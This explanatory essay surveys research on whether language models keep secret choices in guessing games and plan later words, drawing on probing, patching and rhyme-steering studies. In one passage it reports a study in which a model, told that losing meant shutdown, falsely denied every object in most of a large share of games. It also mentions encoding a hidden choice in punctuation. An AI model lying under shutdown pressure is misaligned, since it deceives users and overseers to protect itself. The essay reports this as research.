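Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss the same puzzle in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. Suppose the user gives up and asks the chatbot what the object was, and it names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A player who had settled on an object at the start would name the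 same one both times.

Shanahan and colleagues say that all the objects that fit the answers so far exist in superposition, meaning a probability distribution over the possibilities. Each new answer removes some of these objects. Similarly, they say a chatbot maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation instead of committing to one at the start, more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script. They take no position on whether the network represents any of these characters internally. The superposition describes how the conversation could continue, so it doesn't imply that the network keeps a list of the remaining objects.

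If regenerating the reply produces a different object, the conversation up to that point had not determined which object the model would name. Getting the same object every time doesn't show that the model chose it at the start, because the earlier answers may have left only one plausible object.

### Branching the conversation

A more thorough test is to save the conversation right after "Ready" and continue it in several copies. In each copy, the tester asks different questions, or the same questions with new random draws, and finally asks for the number. Saving the text is enough, because the network can recompute everything else from it. If the model had settled on a number by "Ready", it should give that number in every copy, and all its other answers should fit it.

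In this invented example, the model has to think of a number from 1 to 10.

| Copy | Question | Answer | Numbers that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is it even? | No | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| A | Is it more than 5? | Yes | 7, 9 |
| A | Is it divisible by 3? | No | 7 |
| B | Is it more than 5? | No | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | Is it even? | Yes | 2, 4 |
| B | Is it more than 3? | Yes | 4 |

Each copy is consistent on its own, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect anything. But no number is both more than 5 and not more than 5, so unless the model made a mistake, it hadn't picked a number when it wrote "Ready".

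This can happen even at temperature zero. With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, the questions in copy A would lead to 7 every time and those in copy B to 4 every time, so a fixed list of questions determines the result. But when the model writes "Ready", the user hasn't asked those questions yet, and a player who has already chosen a number gives the same one whatever the questions are.

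saurous also suggested having the model write both the questions and the answers. A commenter replied that in this version the model does choose a number at "Ready" if the temperature is zero. The number would indeed be determined by then, but only in the sense in which the thousandth digit of pi is determined when a program prints the first.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a variation that uses both kinds of decoding. The model plays at temperature zero until the user asks for the number, and only that last reply is sampled. If repeated games end in different numbers, the difference must have arisen in the last reply, since everything before it was identical. However, a commenter on *There is no one there*, a blog post about a similar experiment, points out that rounding can make outputs vary even at temperature zero, so the tester should sample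 the last reply from copies of one saved conversation instead of replaying the game.

### Consistent answers without a number

Another commenter in the thread objected that the question is unscientific, because nobody can prove either view as long as the model's answers are consistent. This is right for a single game. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes a host who has no number but never gets caught. For each question, the host picks at random one of the numbers that fit all the earlier answers, replies as if it were the secret, and then forgets it.

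In the game with ten numbers, a host who has chosen at random answers "not even" and then "more than 5" if the number is 7 or 9, which has probability 2/10. The host without a number says "not even" with probability 5/10. Two of the five remaining numbers are more than 5, so the second answer has probability 2/5, and the product is again 2/10. By the chain rule, the two hosts' probabilities match for any series of questions.

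Kocakir and Ugurdag confirmed this in simulations of Bulls-and-Cows, in which the secret is a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. A simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. A third host also never contradicted itself, but cheated by always giving the answer that left the most possible numbers. Against this host, the player needed 8.37 guesses.

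The branching test can distinguish these hosts. Copies of a host who has chosen a number all reveal that number, while copies of a host who improvises usually reveal different ones. But if a model's copies all output 7, the test can't show whether the network already represented 7 at "Ready" or computes it only when someone asks. Finding out requires measurements inside the network.

### Experiments with hidden choices

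In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (earlier titled "LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory"), Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 models pick a number when told to think of one. A model that has picked a number from 1 to 10 and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of the questions "Is it 1?" to "Is it 10?". If each question is asked in separate conversations, the ten rates of "yes" should therefore add up to 1, even if the model prefers some numbers to others.

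With 200 conversations per question, the sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. After replying that they would think of a number, these models answered "no" to nearly every possible one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and any single guess is probably wrong.

A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model has picked a number, because a host who improvises would also say yes to each question one time in ten. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers, but its sum was 2.18 when it had to choose from 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it had to choose from 1 to 20. When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1 in the game with ten numbers, the model behaved roughly as if it had a fixed favorite. It said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations, to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to any other number.

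Huang and colleagues also had two models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a stored choice, but most of the failures can't be due to that alone. In a control experiment, they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen and also gave it the correct rankings of the objects, and it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games.

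In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a model to choose secretly from ten numbers or ten objects, and another model asked it yes/no questions. After every turn, they branched the conversation by copying it and asking the copy which item it had selected. The choosing model ran at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. Every model with a reported figure changed its answer at least once in at least 94% of games. In the number game, GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 on 17%. Allowing written reasoning made some models more consistent and others less so.

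Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov objects that the question about the selected item adds new text, so the reply shows only what the model favors after reading it. The model may have had no earlier belief about the item, so a change in its answer from turn to turn doesn't show that a belief changed.

To test this, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and continued the conversation with "DONE". When he later asked copies of the saved state which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. In a second version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8. The models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift from turn to turn almost disappeared. In a third, he let the model sample a choice and put it into the conversation, and later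 answers agreed with it in about 99% of copies. These models can therefore report a choice reliably once it is in the text.

This also helps explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play twenty questions, then split each game into copies that each asked about a different remaining object. Without threats or incentives, no model denied every object. But the required format made the model write down its selected object on every turn, so the choice was in the text. The test would also have missed a model that said yes to two objects. When told that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games, even though it had written one down.

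In the most recent test, from November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode. ChatGPT said each time that it had picked a number, and each time its answers began to contradict one another between the fourth and seventh guess. In one game, its first six answers fit only 73685, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were right. In four games it named a number at the end, and each number contradicted at least four of its answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten the number.

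Five games are too few for a precise failure rate, but they show how hard improvising is. Until the first contradiction, the answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. By the middle of a game, though, very few answers are still possible, and the model has to work them out from the whole history. In the simulations, a host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

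### Looking for the number inside the network

The main results of these experiments are based on the models' answers or the probabilities of those answers, so they don't rule out that a network represents a number at "Ready" and then doesn't use it.

A language model can represent a word without writing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Claude models were told to think about a given word while writing an unrelated sentence, the word was detectable in their hidden states. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 it faded by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the sentence. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* found the same basic effect in every open model tested, the smallest of which had 270 million parameters. Anthropic also describes patterns in Claude's hidden states that are each linked to a particular word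 and can be active while the model writes something else.

In the experiments with a given word, however, the network only had to keep representing something it had read in the prompt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) instead studies models with a hidden word trained into them, and records their hidden states while they consider the word without revealing it. That word is part of the weights, so it is the same in every conversation. Neither case shows a model making its own choice and keeping it secret.

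A fixed prompt produces only one set of hidden states at "Ready", so a probe trained to find the chosen number would have no variation to learn from. Researchers would have to vary the wording of the request and check whether a probe could predict which number each version leads to. They could then replace the hidden states from one version with those from another and see whether the later answers change to match. If the answers did match, this would be good evidence that the network represents a number and uses it, although each version would still lead to the same number in every game.

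### Writing the number down

The easiest way for a model to keep a secret number is to write it somewhere the user can't see, such as in hidden reasoning. If the model writes "I'll take 62" there and then says "Ready", it reads 62 again on every later turn, as long as the software keeps the reasoning.

A model told to think of a number often doesn't pick one. According to the documentation that Kocakir and Ugurdag reviewed, many services discard the model's reasoning after each turn, along with any number it picked there. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers choose to keep it. It isn't documented whether consumer voice products keep it.

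Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, measured how much such notes help. Four open models of 20 to 235 billion parameters played two games. In the first, the model thought of a word and another player guessed its letters. In the second, the model played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into copies. In one copy the model had to reveal its secret, and in each of the others it had to say whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all were meant to fit the conversation. A model passed if it said yes only to the secret it had revealed. The table shows the range across the four models, with 50 games per model and condition.

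| What the model could read | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The short notes were about a tenth as long as the full reasoning. Commercial-style memory systems, which store and look up parts of the conversation, scored no higher than 14% on Hangman because the secret had never been in the conversation.

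Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model whose only input is the conversation can't reliably answer according to a secret word while the conversation still allows more than one. Suppose that "apple" and "angle" both fit so far and the user guesses the letter P. The right answer depends on which word is the secret, but the model's input is the same in both cases, so its output probabilities are too. The proof assumes that the secret could be either word, so it doesn't apply to a model that uses "apple" in every game, which has no choice to store.

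Success with a scratchpad also doesn't show when a model made its choice. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the model is told to think of four numbers, set one aside, and then shuffle and remove the rest in steps which guarantee that the last number left equals the one set aside. Models that answered without written reasoning got matching numbers in 0 to 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, got them in all 150 trials. But DeepSeek-R1 could have waited until the final question to pick its four numbers and work through all the steps.

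Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could also write its chosen object into the visible conversation in coded form. In the simplest case, a model that sometimes says "Ready." and sometimes "Ready!" could use the punctuation to record which of two options it picked.

To make the game verifiable, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program, rather than the model, draw the number, store it outside the conversation and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the program publishes a code that is computed from the number and some random data but doesn't reveal the number. After the game, it discloses the number and the random data so that the user can recompute the code and check that the number never changed.

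## Can a story's content be read from the model before it writes?

When a model is given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and told to add a new animal, it adds a chatty parrot. The parrot appears only partway through the reply, but with greedy decoding the prompt already determines it. Researchers have therefore looked for the animal in the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything.

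They use a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the reply from a hidden state. To train one, they run the model on many prompts, save the hidden state h at the last token of each, and let the model write its replies. Each reply supplies a label, such as "parrot". A linear probe then computes

P(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

and training adjusts the numbers in W and b until the right labels get high probabilities. Some probes have a small extra layer in between. The language model itself doesn't change, and the researchers test the probe on prompts that they kept out of its training.

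If the probe beats chance on new prompts, the hidden state contains information that correlates with the label, but that information may not be about the future text. Suppose that half the openings are set at a pond and half in a wood, and that the model writes about a duck after 80% of the pond openings and a fox after 80% of the wood openings. A probe that detects only the setting will predict the right animal 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even if the network hasn't represented any animal yet.

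Perfect predictions from a probe wouldn't prove that the model plans, either. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, even though the model can produce each number without planning.

### The animal in the next sentence

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes for six properties of a reply. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

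| Task for the model | What the probe predicted | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a general instruction | Length of the reply in tokens | No correlation |
| Solve a math problem in steps | Number of steps | No correlation |
| Add a new animal to a story | Which of four animals | 25% |
| Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options | 20% |
| Analyze a hard question, then answer | Whether the answer would be right | 50% |
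| Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | Whether the verdict would match the facts | 50% |

In the animal task, the model received the first sentence of a simple children's story and had to continue with one sentence introducing a new animal character. Dong and colleagues labeled each prompt with the animal in the model's greedy completion, so each prompt had exactly one right answer. They balanced the data so that each animal was equally common, trained probes of different sizes on different layers, and kept a fifth of the examples for the final test.

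The probes beat chance on all four classification tasks, for both base and chat models. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one collection of stories also beat chance on another. Within each model family, probes scored higher on larger models.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of the reply as soon as they have read the prompt. But they define planning as probe accuracy above chance, and the pond example would meet that definition. In the sample stories they put in the prompts for base models, a lonely girl meets a puppy and a family on a woodland hike meets a squirrel. If real completions follow such associations, a probe can predict the animal with some accuracy by detecting loneliness or a family outing. Success on a second collection of stories doesn't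 solve this problem, because the same associations probably hold there. The researchers say that further study is needed to determine whether these representations influence the reply.

Researchers can check how much a probe depends on the writing model by probing a different model that has read the same text but won't write the reply. Zur and colleagues predicted the odds of Llama's possible answers partway through its reasoning. The error was 0.11 with Llama's own hidden states, 0.19 with those of Gemma-2 2B, and 0.85 when all the probability was put on the most common answer. So most of what the probe could predict was available to any capable model that read the text. The remaining gap may come from information specific to Llama, or from Gemma being a weaker model. The experiment covered only ten questions, and the training and test positions came from the same replies, where neighboring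 tokens often have similar odds.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the reply, up to the token before the animal's name. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and returns to the overall plan as the context builds up. However, they had trained these probes at the end of the prompt. The model may represent the animal differently once it is writing, and the probes would then miss information that is still there. The late rise is easier to explain, since just before the name the model has to compute probabilities for the animal itself.

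### Swapping the hidden state

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They took the first sentences of 1,000 stories, kept the prompts (usually 600 or more) that led to one of the four most common animals, and trained similar probes. They scored the probes by F1, averaged over the four animals. F1 combines how many cases of an animal the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that animal. On Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, close to the original result. Probes on two Qwen3 models scored near 0.6, and those on the other models stayed below 0.5.

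If the probe already scores well on a property in the second layer, it is more likely to be detecting the prompt's words than the result of a long computation.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with a randomly chosen prompt that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first prompt, they used activation patching to replace the hidden states of that prompt's last token, in all layers, with those from the second prompt. If those states contained the choice of animal and the model relied on it, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story.

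The patch changed the animal to the intended one in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and changed the animal at all in fewer than 30%. Llama-3 8B, the one model that both teams studied, responded more than the others. Even these changes may not reflect a transferred plan. The patch also forces the reply to begin with the second prompt's first token, and a different opening word can lead to a different animal. And if the changes were spread randomly among the other three common animals, a third of them would match the intended animal by chance.

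This test's main limit is that it patched only one position. As the model writes, it can still attend to the hidden states of every earlier token in the prompt, which describe the original story. If the network represents a fox at several positions, replacing one of them may have little effect. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that when several features are relevant, one would have to change them all. Patching every position wouldn't help, because that amounts to giving the model the second prompt, and the animal would switch whether or not the network had planned it. A better test would change only the information about the animal, at all positions, and leave the car and the garage unchanged. Existing methods come close to this by moving hidden states across a probe's boundary between two labels.

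The experiment undermines the claim that the last position, where the probes had found their signal, holds a plan. There could still be one elsewhere in the prompt's hidden states.

Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the model plans here. Their definition of planning requires words that prepare for the planned one. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage" while Mia and her father polished their car. Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing the animal.

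Patching and steering can give positive results in other settings. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that simple probes can predict, before a reasoning model starts to reason, whether it will call an outside tool. Pushing the hidden states toward the opposite decision flipped some outcomes, while a push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. But calling a tool is a yes-or-no decision about what to do with a request, and a model could make it without computing any of the text that follows.

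### Probing ordinary text

If models routinely worked out their sentences in advance, probes should be able to predict later words in any kind of text. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* as a control for an experiment on rhyme. They had models from three families continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, using greedy decoding, and trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five.

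Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better in any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies. With about 21,000 test positions, the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large effect by chance.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't hold a detailed script of upcoming words, at least in a form that a linear probe can find. It is weaker evidence against a looser plan. The probe had to predict the exact token at an exact distance, so if the network represented only "a fox will appear soon", the probe would fail when the fox came one token earlier or later. The animal probes only had to predict the animal, wherever it appeared. The probes for ordinary text were also very large for their training data. A linear probe on Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, needs about 778 million weights (5,120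 numbers in the hidden state times 151,936 possible tokens), and 1,000 training passages provide only around 100,000 examples. But the same method did much better on the last word of a rhyming couplet, so the shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

### Expected length

The length of a reply is easier to predict than its words, and predicting it helps companies that run models decide how much memory to reserve for each request. But replies to the same prompt can vary in length. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, sampled 16 replies per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In six representative prompts, the longest reply was 2 to 4 times as long as the median.

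Earlier methods trained on the length of a single sampled reply. Wang and colleagues instead sorted the 16 lengths into bins and trained a probe on the last prompt token to predict the whole histogram. They then compared the median of the predicted histogram with the median length of the real replies. The table shows the average error in tokens across math, coding, long texts and chat.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
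|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every prompt | 131.75 | 94.73 |
| Separate model that reads the prompt | 89.23 | 64.50 |
| Probe trained on single lengths | 64.23 | 49.08 |
| Probe trained on histograms | 56.78 | 44.31 |

The separate model is a rough check on how much can be predicted from the prompt's wording alone. It removes a good part of the error, and the probes on the model's own hidden states remove more. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about length beyond what an outside reader can infer, although the separate model may simply be less capable. Single replies differed from their prompt's median length by an average of 43 tokens for Qwen and 37 for Llama, and a predictor that uses only the prompt can't remove that part of the uncertainty about a particular reply.

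There is also causal evidence for models that reason in writing. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden states of the question. It also found that changing the strength of one direction in those states changes how much the model reasons, possibly by making the token that ends the reasoning more or less likely. This passes a test that the animal probes failed, though mostly on models from the Qwen family. Still, a tendency to stop earlier or later is much simpler than a plan for what to write.

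The length is also not fixed when the prompt ends. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took the beginning of an existing piece of reasoning and replaced only its first token. A first token typical of long reasoning made the continuation longer, and one typical of short reasoning made it shorter. So the prompt sets a range of likely lengths, and the first randomly sampled token can shift that range.

Length instructions complicate these measurements. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models to hit a word count, tried to predict a reply's final length from the hidden states at its first token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10, and the length training made it stronger. They take these results as a sign that the model plans its length. But if the test prompts state a target length, as the training prompts do, a probe could do well by detecting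 the requested number. Its score would then rise as the model got better at hitting the target, even if the way the model plans didn't change.

### How varied the answers will be

Hidden states can also indicate whether a model will give the same answer every time. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, looked for a way to detect invented facts with little compute. A model that hasn't learned the capital of France might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin in different samples, instead of "Paris" every time. Semantic entropy measures this spread by grouping answers that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one outcome, and taking the entropy over the groups.

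For each question, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labeled it high or low. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from a single hidden state. For short answers, probes near the end of the answer scored between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers, depending on the model and the questions. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random high-entropy question above a random low-entropy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse.

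Some of this success came from a shortcut. Many questions in one medical set ask for a yes or a no, so they have few possible answers and low entropy, and a probe could score well on them by recognizing the type of question. Kossen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran another test whose result is harder to explain by a shortcut. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell by almost three quarters. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training had included no such passages. This test used the probe near the end of the answer, so it only indirectly supports the result for the end of the prompt.

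*SEReDeEP* (2025) extended the approach to models that look up documents before answering. *No answer needed* trained a related probe on trivia questions to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, again before the model had written anything. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the probe carried over to other kinds of factual questions.

Applied to stories, such a probe might distinguish "Tell me a story" from a request for one exact sentence. But it might fail, because varied answers in these experiments mostly meant that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, whereas a request for a story can be met with many different stories.

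### Asking the model instead

Asking a model what it is going to write would be simpler. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its reply would be. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

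The trained models also predicted themselves better than other models did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama. Here too, comparing against another model helps separate what an observer could learn from what only the model itself can access.

These successes involved short replies. When asked for the name of the main character in a story they would write, or for the length of their reply, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by computing the reply internally and then extracting the requested property, in one forward pass. That could work for a single word but not for a story, where the main character's name may depend on many tokens the model hasn't written yet.

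This failure doesn't prove that the information is missing. Dong and colleagues asked chat models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them. The estimates hardly correlated with the real lengths, even though probes on the same models predicted length well. *No answer needed* found that its probe predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. A hidden state can contain information that a model doesn't report when asked, so self-reports can't replace probes.

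Binder and colleagues' models could, however, partly predict how their short replies would vary. Suppose that a model, when asked for an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is asked to predict the second letter of its answer, it should answer "a" 70% of the time. After Llama was trained on its own behavior, its predictions in a task of this kind were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, down from 23.0. All its training examples were sampled at temperature zero, so they didn't directly show how often it would give other answers.

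### A probe for the whole distribution

Labels from greedy decoding don't show this spread. Suppose one prompt leads to a dragon in 65% of sampled stories and another in 95%. Greedy decoding may produce a dragon for both, and a probe trained on those labels would learn to treat the prompts alike. Dong and colleagues suggest using averages over about ten samples, or training the probe to predict a distribution, but leave this for later work.

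For such a probe, accuracy is the wrong measure. With a 65% chance of a dragon and a 35% chance of a fox, even a perfect probe that always names the likelier hero will be wrong about 35 stories in 100. What matters is whether it predicts the right odds. If p is the model's distribution over heroes and q is the probe's prediction, the average loss in standard training is

−Σ p_k log₂ q_k = H(p) + D(p‖q)

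Here H(p) is the entropy of the hero, and D(p‖q) is the divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. In the toy tree, the loss can't fall below 0.934 bits. In principle, with enough prompts, training on one sampled story per prompt leads to the same best prediction, because the random labels average out. Checking the odds for a particular prompt still takes many samples. The measured share of dragons would typically be off by about 15 percentage points with ten stories and about 1.5 with 1,000.

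As in the search for a secret number, the experiment would need many different prompts. The researchers would have to decide which heroes or plots count as the same, as in semantic entropy, and test the probe on new prompts. They would also have to compare it with a probe on another model's hidden states and with a guess based on the average odds across all prompts. Wang and colleagues already predict a distribution from the end of the prompt, but only for length. Zur and colleagues predict a distribution over answers, but from the middle of the reasoning, and they use the resampling method of Bigelow and colleagues to estimate the odds.

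To test whether the network uses the representation the probe finds, researchers would then have to change that representation and sample again. Suppose weakening the representation of a dragon cut the share of dragon stories from 65% to 40%, while an equally strong change in an unrelated direction left it at 65%. That would show that the network uses the representation in determining how likely a dragon story is. A single story couldn't show this, because some stories would have had a fox even without the change.

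## When the ending is fixed, does the model write towards it?

In the 2023 debate over whether ChatGPT plans its stories, one user described a small experiment. ChatGPT had written a sentence that ended with "focus on the good times and develop from the negatives", and the user asked for a new sentence with the same ending. The reply was slow to arrive, and it put "When faced with challenges" in front of the ending. The user thought a system that works out one word at a time couldn't do this, so ChatGPT must have computed the whole answer first or at least looked several tokens ahead.

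The delay is weak evidence because ChatGPT was serving a huge number of people at the time, and Benzon had sometimes waited more than a minute for a reply. The network also does about the same amount of work for every token, so a harder request doesn't take longer unless the reply is longer.

The sentence is also weak evidence because many openings would fit this ending. The ending is a complete piece of advice, so "If you feel sad" or "In hard times" would have led into it equally well. ChatGPT could have begun with a common opening for advice and then copied the ending from the conversation, although it did not reproduce it exactly, since it added a comma after "times". An ending such as "than her brother's bicycle" would restrict the opening more, because it makes sense only if the sentence already contains a comparison, as in "Her scooter was faster".

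Fixed endings test planning better than open stories do. A model can finish an open story well without planning, because it can choose an ending that suits what it has already written. A fixed ending only works if the earlier text leads to it, and not every opening does. The test is better still if the final word isn't in the prompt, as with a rhyme or the answer to a question, because the model then has to work out the word instead of rereading it.

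### Making room for a later word

The smallest example is a two-word continuation, such as completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that the model hasn't written yet. Suppose the model would name an accountant 70% of the time and a bookkeeper 30% of the time. By the chain rule, "an" should then have a probability of 0.7, just as a request for a fox changes the right probabilities for a story's first word.

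Hanna and Ameisen use this example to separate the two parts of their definition of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write "an" before it. A model can plan forward without planning backward. After "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and that representation may lead it to write "Austin" two words later. But it could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

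A correct "an" doesn't prove that the model represented the noun in advance or used it to choose the article. The model may have learned only that "an" often follows descriptions of financial work. Researchers can test this by changing the model's representation of the noun and checking whether the article changes.

### A rhyme held before the line begins

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In 2025, the company's researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

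The researchers had trained a second network to break Haiku's computation down into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which then activated the features for those two words. Both words were still possible, which fits the general rule that hidden states can represent the options before a random draw but not its result.

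The researchers then changed these features. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. The new line also dropped the comparison with a starving animal, so the feature had influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which makes this a case of backward planning.

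In a wider test on 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", whether or not the word rhymed. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it would normally have written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to the word well. Another line ended "helpful and green", which hardly leads up to it. The 70% counts only final words, so it measures forward planning, and the evidence for backward planning comes from the individual lines.

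The injection worked at the line break but had no effect at the other tokens the researchers tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions. It had to promote a particular later token, and suppressing it early had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word, when features for the sound of the rhyme combined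 with features for compulsion, which came from "had to grab". So a model can produce an acceptable rhyming line by choosing the rhyme just before writing it.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues tested it on 60 short programming problems that it could solve. One was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" in the program because Python counts from zero. A feature for this "1" was already active just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket immediately, and the program failed its test.

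Another of their examples is less convincing. The model wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find". In a request to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", "find" comes before "tetrahedral", so the hidden state there can't yet reflect which formula the program needs. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but this may be because it disrupted how the model processed the request.

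Their method also has a category for unclear cases, which includes every case where the target word already appears in the prompt. The 2023 sentence about good times would belong in that category.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Maar and colleagues therefore developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had a Claude model write 105 first lines for each. They then steered the models much as Zur and colleagues had steered Llama, by adding the difference between two groups' average hidden states, but at only one token near the end of the first line.

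The vector changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the second line ended in the new rhyme with steering about as often as it ended in the correct rhyme without steering. The words before the rhyme also changed. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

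To test whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Nothing in the text now called for a rhyme, so if the model still chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance, the remaining words must have favored it. This happened in all 23 models. When the researchers had steered a line toward a particular rhyme, the model also tended to fill in a word with that rhyme. This second result is harder to explain by a shared topic, because the steered lines followed the same first lines and still favored different rhymes. A shared topic could explain the first result, since a line about birds may suggest both "wing" and "sing".

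The vectors mostly changed the rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light", the probability of either changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were more specific to individual words. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for particular words may emerge in larger models.

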